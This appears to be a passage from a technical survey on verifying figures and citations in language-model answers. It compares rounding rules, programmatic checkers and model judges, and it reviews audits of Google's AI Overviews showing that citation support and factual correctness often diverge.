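The loosest rules accept answers calculated with the wrong denominator. With the 5% rule, the verdict depends on whether the person who wrote the reference answer rounded it first. The rule can also accept a figure from the wrong period. If a company's revenue grew by 4%, last year's figure is less than 4% below this year's, so the program would accept either one.

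A rule can also be too strict. A tolerance based on the source's last digit rejects "$413 million", although accountants would accept that rounding. For percentages, "within 0.5%" is ambiguous, because it could mean 0.5% of the value or half a percentage point. If the source gives a growth rate of 6.34%, the first reading allows 6.31% to 6.37% and the second allows 5.84% to 6.84%, so the rule has to specify which one applies.

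Trailing zeros can also cause problems. Zhang and colleagues round both figures to the coarser of their two precisions, and they judge a figure's precision by its last non-zero digit. This works well for a number like 1,230,000, which probably isn't exact to the last dollar. But read literally, the rule would treat "6.0%" as accurate only to a whole percent, so 6.3% would match it, even though people write the zero to signal precision.

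### How a program checks a figure

A full check of a figure by program has three steps:

1. The program ties the figure to one cell or record in the source, with its subject, measure, period and unit. For "$413 million", that is Northmere's revenue in 2024 in millions of dollars.
2. It compares the two values under a stated tolerance.
3. If the source doesn't state the figure, as with the growth rate, the program fetches the inputs and calculates the result with a formula that it did not take from the answer.

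The last condition is easy to overlook, but without it a program could reuse the answer's own formula, divide 24.6 by 412.6, get 6.0% and confirm the mistake. Zhang and colleagues give a real example, in which a fund bought a 90% interest in a venture that purchased a shopping centre for $62.1 million. Asked what the fund paid, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of the purchase price and answered $55.9 million. Their input and multiplication were correct, but they left out the mortgage debt, which they could have calculated from the table. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct answer, $20.2 million.

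Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, concentrates on the first two steps and on what the user sees. The system fetches records from a database, each with an indicator, a country or other entity, a date, a value and a unit. When the model writes a number, it attaches a tag pointing to one of these records. The program that displays the answer then compares the number with the record and adds a mark if they match. In Solatorio's example, the record gives 5.7% for the Philippines' economic growth in 2024. If the model writes "5.7%", the number gets a mark when it has the right tag but not when it has no tag, even though it is correct.

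The display program adds the marks, so a model can't get a number marked by writing "verified" or a tick next to it. But if the model doesn't tag most of its numbers, most will stay unmarked, and users may conclude that the system is unreliable or stop looking at the marks. The model also can't link a figure it calculated to a record unless the database happens to contain that figure, so Northmere's growth rate would probably stay unmarked whether it was right or wrong.

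*VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) tested a related check on real model output. An ordinary program worked out the best combination of credit cards for a household's spending, and a language model explained the result. The model also had to list its claims and declare which evidence, names and numbers each one used. A checker then looked up every declared number in a list of the numbers the program had produced. If any claim failed, the model got the error messages and one chance to repair its claims. Each model wrote 150 explanations with the full evidence in its prompt.

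| Model | Number errors before repair | Claims with number errors after one repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 388 | 97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 182 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 1 |

The 388 errors in the first row may include amounts that GPT-4o-mini got right, because the checker required an exact match of characters. For example, "2400.0" failed if the list had "2400.00". Three people examined a sample of 25 claims, and all three accepted the figures in four claims that the checker had rejected, mainly for reasons like this. Nobody has counted how many of the 388 errors would remain if the comparison ignored such differences.

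Sonnet's zero is more informative, though the task was mostly copying because the prompt gave Sonnet the evidence and the list of allowed numbers. When Gupta gave it only a short summary, 196 of its claims still had number errors after a repair. Even with full evidence, 47.9% of Sonnet's claims failed the checks before repair. Almost all of these cited the wrong type of evidence for the type of claim, an error that a score for numbers alone would not detect.

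### A model judge and a program on the same answers

Hall and colleagues come closest to testing the two views directly. They had GPT-5.5 and other models answer numerical questions about company filings, then had several checkers judge the same answers. One was a model judge, which used the question and the evidence to decide whether to accept each answer. Another was their own program, VeriFin.

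VeriFin relies on XBRL, a system of tags that US companies attach to the figures in their filings so that software can read each figure's measure, period and unit. A language model first proposes what to look up and how to calculate the result. VeriFin does the calculation only if it can tie every input to a tagged figure and find the formula in the question, the filing or a fixed list of financial definitions. Otherwise, it makes no decision about the answer. For Apple's total operating expenses in 2025, for instance, it adds $34,550 million for research and development to $27,601 million for selling and administration to get $62,151 million. It then accepts or rejects the answer.

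Hall and colleagues report how many wrong answers each checker accepted, and the judge's other counts follow from its published accuracy and precision. For GPT-5.5's answers they come to:

| Question set | Wrong answers | Judge: wrong ones accepted | Judge: right ones rejected | VeriFin: wrong ones accepted | VeriFin: right ones rejected | VeriFin: no decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench (67 questions) | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 20 |
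| XBRLFiling (600) | 3 | 1 | 43 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| TAT-DQA (403) | 31 or 32 | 31 | 1 | 0 | 28 | 80 |

On FinanceBench and TAT-DQA, the judge accepted almost every answer. Its accuracy on TAT-DQA was 92%, but a program that approved every answer would have done just as well. This is fairly strong evidence that a general grader can miss wrong figures even when a capable model wrote the answers.

The program accepted no wrong answers, but it also refused many right ones. On FinanceBench, it accepted 34 of the 57 right answers. It would suit a bank that wants to accept some figures automatically and send the rest to staff, but would frustrate someone who just wants an answer.

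The tests also somewhat favored VeriFin. Hall and colleagues built the XBRLFiling questions from calculations declared in the filings, which is one place VeriFin looks for formulas. For FinanceBench, 19 of the 59 metrics in VeriFin's list of definitions were specific to that test. And accepting 34 correct answers and no wrong ones is still compatible with a true precision as low as about 90%.

VeriFin has falsely rejected some answers because it made errors of period and subject, which it is supposed to catch. It once checked a correct figure for 2025 against the filing's 2026 figures, and in another case it confused the net value of a company's property and equipment with the gross value. Its arithmetic can't go wrong, but a language model still helps decide which figures go into it.

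### Graders that reject correct figures

Model graders can also be too strict. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*, Devasier, Putta and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn statistics from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, into about 100,000 short claims. They allowed the model to round so that the claims would sound natural. One grader, Llama 3.3 70B, frequently marked a claim false if it involved any rounding, so the researchers had to change the prompt to permit minor rounding differences. The other grader, Qwen3, marked about 5% of the claims false, and most of those verdicts were also about rounding.

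Both graders could read the numbers but lacked a rule about tolerance. A prompt can easily leave out such a rule, whereas a program cannot run without one. Adding the rule to the prompt in one sentence may be enough for some graders, which supports the view that the general grader can keep checking figures.

Programs can also wrongly flag figures because of their format. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) used a rule-based detector to look for invented figures in financial text. The detector flagged some figures that a model had copied faithfully from company filings, because the model had written them in a form like "$X million" that matched one of the detector's rules.

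Some models report errors everywhere when asked to look for them. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) used the balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements of 43 large US companies. In some copies, a program changed one figure by 0.5% to 20%, or slightly more, so that the statements no longer added up. Models then judged whether each set was consistent. The main test had 43 clean sets and 62 with a detectable error.

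Nine of the 14 models that completed the test flagged at least 95% of the clean sets. Seven of those nine, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged every set they were given, so they caught every error but did not distinguish sets with errors from clean ones. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, classified all 105 sets correctly.

The false alarms were rarely caused by arithmetic mistakes. For example, GPT-4.1 correctly added Cisco's cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then flagged a mismatch with the statement's total current assets of $35.0 billion. The simplified statement had left out other current assets that the total included. Panda's prompt listed simple relationships for the models to check, which probably made such false alarms more likely, so the same models might do much better if the prompt noted that items could be missing.

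Sonnet 4's perfect score was also partly due to how the test was made. A change of 0.5% turned $532 million into $534.66 million, and the decimals stood out in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures, Sonnet 4 still raised no false alarms but caught only 79% of the errors.

Panda also tested a program with 15 fixed accounting rules. It raised no false alarms, but it missed 47% of the errors in the full collection because they broke relationships it didn't check. With 30 rules, it caught every error but also flagged every clean set. The extra rules needed items that the simplified statements didn't show, so adding rules alone couldn't solve the problem.

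### Whether better models make the test unnecessary

One could argue that the need for a separate test is temporary, because the errors have declined quickly. In Gupta's test, GPT-4o-mini made hundreds of number errors and Sonnet 4.6 made none. In Hall and colleagues' study, the small model Qwen2.5-7B answered fewer than 120 of the 600 XBRLFiling questions correctly, while GPT-5.5 answered 597 correctly.

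Numerical questions aren't always harder than factual ones. *Climate Finance Bench* (Mankour, Chafai and colleagues, 2025) contains 330 questions about 33 companies' climate and sustainability reports. Some ask for facts, some for figures or calculations, and some for conclusions drawn from several parts of a report. The best system, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 69.7% of the numerical questions correctly and 65.7% of the factual ones. Mankour and colleagues found that some numerical questions required very little calculation, because the company had already done the arithmetic in its report and the model only had to find the result and convert the units.

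The grader, also Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared each answer with a reference answer and gave the same label as a person in 68.7% of cases. It underrated 54 correct answers and overrated 18 incorrect or incomplete ones. These counts cover all the questions, so they don't show whether the grader made more mistakes on numbers than on words.

Newer models still make elementary mistakes with numbers. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on basic operations such as adding, comparing and converting numbers. GPT-5.4 gave exactly the right answer 76.6% of the time with numbers of ordinary length and 40.2% of the time with longer ones. Gemini 3 improved from 63.4% to 85.0% on the longer numbers when it reasoned at length, but used about 21 times as many tokens. On questions about lists of 100 numbers, GPT-5.4 scored 98.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored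 33.9%.

These tests measure skill with numbers but don't involve cited documents. Company reports seldom require adding very long numbers, and a model that can run code doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself. Still, the results show that skill with numbers varies sharply between models of the same generation and from one task to the next, so a developer can't infer it from a model's general quality.

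Training can also improve models that act as checkers. *NumPert* (2025) altered the figures in claims that came with evidence and found that every model it tested was highly vulnerable to the changes. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) found similar weaknesses, but training on altered figures substantially reduced them. A general grader might therefore learn to check figures well enough without a program, at least for the kinds of alteration it was trained on.

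Rarer errors also mean that a larger share of a check's rejections are false alarms. On XBRLFiling, VeriFin rejected 40 of GPT-5.5's answers, and 37 of those were right. The program was no worse than it had been with weaker models, but there were only three wrong answers to find. Someone who investigated every rejection would spend most of their time confirming correct figures. A check on a very good model therefore needs a very low rate of false alarms, and whether it is worth having depends on how much harm the few errors it catches would do.

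### A right number on the wrong statement

Programs check numbers best when someone has already organised the data. Hall and colleagues used only questions that needed numerical answers, and for TAT-DQA only those with matching tagged filings. Most documents have no such tags. The newspaper that reported 50,000 visitors to the Carrow Head lighthouse in 2023 printed the number in a sentence, so a program would need a language model to identify what the number referred to and the year it covered. The model could get either wrong before the program compared any numbers.

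A harder problem is that the program compares only values, while a reader takes in the whole sentence. Suppose a model writes "Northmere's profit was $412.6 million" and tags the number with the record for revenue in 2024. The value matches the record, so the number gets a mark under Solatorio's rules. The record's details would show "revenue", but a user who trusted the mark would not look them up. Solatorio acknowledges this limit and warns that people may take a mark on a number as a guarantee of everything around it.

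Gupta's checker leaves even more room for the mistake. It accepts any number on the allowed list, so a claim about one credit card could pass with another card's fee. It also inspects only what the model declares. In one case, the text contained a phrase that the model hadn't declared, the evidence fields were empty, and the claim passed because there was nothing to check. All three human raters rejected it.

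People make the same mistake, including people who study it. According to Panda's summary of earlier research, top models in FAITH fell from 95.6% accuracy on simple lookups to nearly zero on calculations with several variables. The 95.6% figure is in the FAITH paper, but it is Claude Sonnet 4's score on all questions combined. That model scored 97.0% on simple lookups and 80.0% on the calculations, of which there were only ten. The scores near zero belonged to other models. A program that searched the FAITH paper for "95.6" would find it and approve the sentence. To catch the error, a checker has to compare the number's column heading with the wording of the claim.

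## Whether a supported answer is a correct one

A checker can compare every word and figure in an answer with its source, but the source itself may be wrong. Some researchers think support is still the right thing to measure. Others think users need true answers, and that support matters only as far as it helps users get them.

Checking for support is partly a practical choice, because judging truth may require an expert or a fact that nobody has established. A good citation also helps a doubtful reader investigate further. Someone who distrusts the Carrow Head lighthouse's opening date can see that it comes from the tourist board and check the harbour records instead. For some questions, the document determines the correct answer. If a student asks a university's chatbot for the deadline to postpone an exam, the correct answer is the date in the current rules, because those rules set the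 deadline.

But people act on answers. An accurate citation doesn't help a patient who takes the wrong dose, and a system can get a high support score by faithfully copying a bad source. Readers often don't check the sources even when they can. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which these overviews, the AI-written answers that Google shows above its search results, reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. According to ADM+S, an Australian research centre, a court in Munich held Google liable for false claims in its overviews, despite Google's argument that it warns users about errors and that they can check the answers themselves.

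### One hundred answers and two scores

Suppose evaluators judge 100 answers for both support and correctness:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 78 | 9 | 87 |
| Unsupported | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The support score is 87% and the correctness score is 86%, but the two measures disagree on 17 answers. Nine of these are supported but wrong, and eight are unsupported but correct. Kappa between the measures is only about 0.27. A developer who saw only the two scores might wrongly conclude that they measure the same thing and stop paying for one of them.

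With the same two scores, there could be as few as one disagreement or as many as 27. To find the actual number, somebody has to judge the same answers for both support and correctness.

If the developer withholds every unsupported answer, users see 87 answers, of which 78 are correct, so accuracy rises from 86% to about 90%. The rule removes five wrong answers but also eight correct ones, and the other nine wrong answers still reach users. Those nine are the hardest to catch, because the cited source seems to confirm them.

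Support is still some evidence that an answer is correct in this example, since 90% of the supported answers are correct and only 62% of the unsupported ones are. In a real system this evidence could be stronger or weaker, depending on why some supported answers are wrong and some unsupported ones are correct.

### Why the two come apart

A supported answer can be wrong if the search returns the wrong document. A Carrow Head resident asks what the ferry costs, and the system finds the visitors' price list. The answer "A return ticket costs £12" matches the list, but residents pay £6. Xu and colleagues give a real example, in which an overview put the end of the 2026 Oscars at around 10:30 p.m. One cited page gave that time for the 2025 ceremony, and another gave the usual length of the show. The model grader labelled the claim "vague", which counts as supported, though no page gave an end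 time for 2026.

A document can also be about the right subject but false or out of date. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted one made-up recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge summaries. One told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The researchers tested nine models with more than a million prompts, and the models frequently repeated the false advice. A support grader would have to approve those answers, because the advice is in the notes.

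When sources conflict, whether a claim counts as supported depends on the evaluator's rule. One overview described Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* as a 2024 film. A cited Netflix page gave the year as 2024, but a cited Hollywood Reporter page gave 2023. Xu and colleagues count such a claim as unsupported. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) counts a claim as supported if any page cited for it backs it, so this one would pass if it cited the Netflix page. Neither rule establishes which year is right. Both could be defensible if the film opened in cinemas in 2023 and reached Netflix in 2024.

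An answer can also mislead by leaving something out. Every sentence in an answer about a child's head injury might match a hospital's web page, while the answer omits the symptoms that call for an ambulance. A grader that checks claims one at a time can't catch this, because it checks only what the answer says.

The claim about the lighthouse's granite walls is the opposite case, because it is true but its citation doesn't support it. A model may have learned the fact in training and then cited the most closely related page.

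### Three audits of Google's AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues found that about one in nine claims in the overviews lacks support, a result that reached the press in November 2026. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, their program submitted 55,393 trending searches to Google from the United States and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split these into claims and compared each one with the full text of the pages the overview cited.

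Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% were unsupported. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages conflicted on 1.4%. One contradicted claim was that Artemis II orbits the Moon, when according to the cited text the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

The 11% rate may be too high. The program didn't read pages on social media and video sites, which made up about 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every disputed claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The program also wrongly flagged claims based on live data. It often saved weather pages hours or days after Google wrote the overview, when the forecast had changed. Only 48% of claims in the climate category, which was mostly weather, counted as supported.

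Two people checked 100 of the grader's verdicts, and 98 matched the label they agreed on. The model was less reliable at the earlier step of splitting overviews into claims. In a sample, it missed about 17% of the facts, and nobody knows how well the cited pages supported the missed facts. Xu and colleagues also didn't test whether the claims were true.

Oumi, which sells tools for building graders, tested both support and correctness at the request of the *New York Times*. It used OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. In early 2026, about 91% of the overviews it could assess gave the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported. So 52% were right without full support, compared with 8% in the invented table.

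The 52% is easy to misread because correctness concerns only the answer to the question, while full support requires backing for every claim in the overview. An overview that gives the right year with a perfect citation still falls into the 52% if it adds one unsupported remark. Oumi also compared claims only with the fragments of pages that Google's links pointed to, so evidence elsewhere on the page didn't count.

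Oumi ran the same test in late 2025, before Google moved the overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose with the new model, but The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers without full support also rose, from 37% to 56%. A team that tracked only one of these measures would have judged the change good or bad depending on which one it tracked.

Google objected that the questions don't resemble real searches and that some of the reference answers are wrong. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about 3% on a corrected set that Google made. The objection about wrong answers also applies to other tests, because a correctness score, like a support score, comes from comparing an answer with a text (here, OpenAI's answer key) and can be no more reliable than that text.

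### Health questions with four separate measures

The audit by Agnoli and colleagues is the most useful of the three for comparing support with truth, because it measured source quality, support, accuracy and completeness on the same overviews. In September 2026 they submitted to Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test. For each question, physicians had listed what a good answer should include and avoid. Google produced overviews for 96.4% of the questions. Agnoli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade the overviews against the physicians' lists, and HallOumi, an open grader from Oumi, to judge whether the sources supported them.

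| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Statements with a checkable citation that the cited pages support | 47.1%, or 56.7% after correction |
| Factual statements with no citation | 20.8% of all statements |
| Points earned for accuracy | 54.2% |
| Points earned for completeness | 21.6% |
| Overviews with a specific false or harmful claim that physicians had listed | 22.2% of 2,065 |

The correction accounts for HallOumi's strictness. In a sample of 100 statements, HallOumi accepted 51 of the 67 that people found supported and 3 of the 33 that they found unsupported. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 69%.

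Agnoli and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well overviews were supported and how accurate they were. It was 0.01, where 1 would mean that better-supported overviews were always more accurate. Overviews without any citations earned 40.4% of the points for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations earned 39.2%. Mistakes by the two graders would hide part of a real connection, but they could hardly hide a strong one. For shorter questions, the correlation between support and the combined score for accuracy and completeness was 0.06, which is still very weak.

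The researchers offer three explanations, which may all be partly right. The web pages may be out of date or differ from what physicians agree on, so following them closely doesn't help. Gemini may rely mostly on what it learned in training. Or it may write the answer first and then look for matching pages. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without retrieved pages.

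Omissions from the overviews accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, and false or misleading statements for the other 11%. Graders evidently find more errors when told what to look for than when making a general check. By HealthBench's broad criterion, 93.4% of the overviews it applied to contained no factual errors, yet 28% of those that passed made a specific claim that physicians had warned against.

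The three audits report very different support rates for the same product:

| Audit | Questions | Text compared with each claim | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | All the pages cited in the overview | 89.0% |
| Oumi | Difficult factual questions | Linked fragments only | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions, often long | Pages cited for that statement | 56.7% (corrected) |

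Subject matter can't explain the gap. In the health category, Xu and colleagues found 94.8% of claims supported, though from only 74 overviews. Their searches were simpler, they used a different grader, and a claim could draw support from any page the overview listed. Google may also have changed the system between April and September. A support rate therefore means very little without the question set and the rule for comparing claims with sources.

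### References that exist and references that support

Before these audits, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Its program, SourceCheckup, checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support, and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported. An earlier version, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), reports that the program agreed with the consensus of three physicians 88% of the time. GPT-4o is now old, so the figures are mainly useful as a baseline.

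Other audits with similar headlines made a more basic check of the references themselves. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes a cardiology study by Shin, Lee and colleagues in which three models wrote 270 review articles with web search switched on. The researchers compared all 8,050 references with PubMed, a database of medical papers, and found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 29.6% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's.

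Yesil Science presents this as real papers "cited for claims they never actually made", but by its own account, 77% of the errors were PubMed numbers that belonged to a different article, and only 0.6% were invented references. Checking the number doesn't show whether the paper named in the reference supports the claim. The study is good evidence of careless references, but it didn't measure support.

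Genuine references do not prove that an answer is sound. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined 4,979 citations from OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, and confirmed none as fabricated. They state that they did not test whether the references support the tool's clinical claims.

A well-known test of news citations from March 2025 measured whether AI search tools could identify an article from an excerpt. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight tools excerpts from 200 news articles, 1,600 queries in all, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools often gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined. A tool could fail this test and still summarise an article faithfully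 when given the text.

### When a model doesn't believe its source

When a source contradicts what a model learned in training, the model can follow either. Its answer is supported but wrong if it follows a false source, and correct but unsupported if it instead uses correct information from training. How often each happens affects how far scores for support and correctness diverge.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tested this with short records of Czech and Slovak facts. They left some records true, replaced names and dates in others with real but wrong ones, and filled a third group with invented names. Nine open-weight models turned the records into sentences in Czech, Slovak, English or Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. Another model, Kimi K3, rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully each text followed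 its record.

The models were almost as faithful to false records (4.44 on average) as to true ones (4.49). Telling them to treat every record as authoritative made no real difference. In one exception, a record dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620, which a support score has to count as an error.

The models may have copied many false records because they didn't recognise them as false. When Kochelka and colleagues asked them to sort the records into true, false and invented, the best model got 54% right, and guessing would have got about 33%. But disbelief hardly affected the large models, which scored 4.92 on records they had called false and 4.94 on those they had called true. Small models scored lower on records they had called false (3.44 against 3.88), but they had sorted the records at close to chance.

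A different grader would have led to a different conclusion. The measured loss of faithfulness on false records was 0.177 points with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the grader and 0.049 with Kimi K3. Kimi agreed more closely with human ratings, with a weighted kappa of 0.71 against DeepSeek's 0.35 on 108 texts that the researchers had not used to tune the prompt. But Kimi was still biased, scoring texts from true records 0.35 points higher than people did and texts from false records only 0.16 points higher. The difference between these two gaps is larger than the effect the researchers were measuring, so the real effect could be zero.

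Rewriting a record is simpler than answering a question from several documents, where a model has more room to choose what to use. Still, the result fits the Mount Sinai experiment, in which models repeated the planted advice. If models mostly copy what they are given, a high support score may reflect that copying, and whether the answer is true then depends on the documents.

### Finding the fault

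*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. To repair a system, a developer also needs to know what the search found and what the answer left out.

The quickest way to narrow down a fault is to check first whether any retrieved document gives the right answer, and then to judge support and correctness:

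| Right answer in a retrieved document? | Supported? | Correct? | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | The model ignored or misread the document |
| Yes | Yes | No | The model followed a worse source |
| Yes | No | Yes | The model cited the wrong passage, or none |
| No | Yes | No | The search, or the documents it searches |
| No | No | No | The search failed, and the model should have declined |
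| No | No | Yes | The model answered from memory or guessed |

If no retrieved document has the right answer, the next step is to search the rest of the collection. Suppose this was true of all nine supported but wrong answers in the invented table. For six of them, the team finds a newer page that the search missed. For the other three, the collection contains only the error. A better search could fix at most six, and someone would have to correct the documents to fix the other three. Better citations would fix none of the nine, though they might fix some of the eight answers that were correct but unsupported.

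A developer can test whether a model uses a passage or only cites it by changing a fact in the passage and running the question again. If the tourist board's page now gives 1902 as the lighthouse's opening date and the model still answers 1871, the page had little influence on the answer.

Source quality is harder to score. Agnoli and colleagues rated web pages with two established checklists for health sites, which cover things like named authors, dates and disclosed funding. The ratings barely correlated with the overviews' accuracy and completeness (−0.05 for one checklist and 0.10 for the other). A page can name its author and date and still be wrong, so a developer has to check the facts in at least a sample of the documents.

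Checking completeness also takes preparation, because someone has to list what the answer should contain. The physicians' lists for Agnoli and colleagues' questions had 41,180 items, and physicians don't always agree on whether an answer satisfies an item. On a sample of 3,000 gradings, GPT-4.1 matched the physicians slightly better (F1 of 0.71) than the physicians matched each other (0.68).

Outside auditors can't do the first step in the table for a product like AI Overviews. Oumi points out that Google may give Gemini text beyond the linked fragments, or sources it never shows users. An auditor who finds a supported but false claim therefore can't tell whether Gemini received a better page and didn't use it, or never received one.
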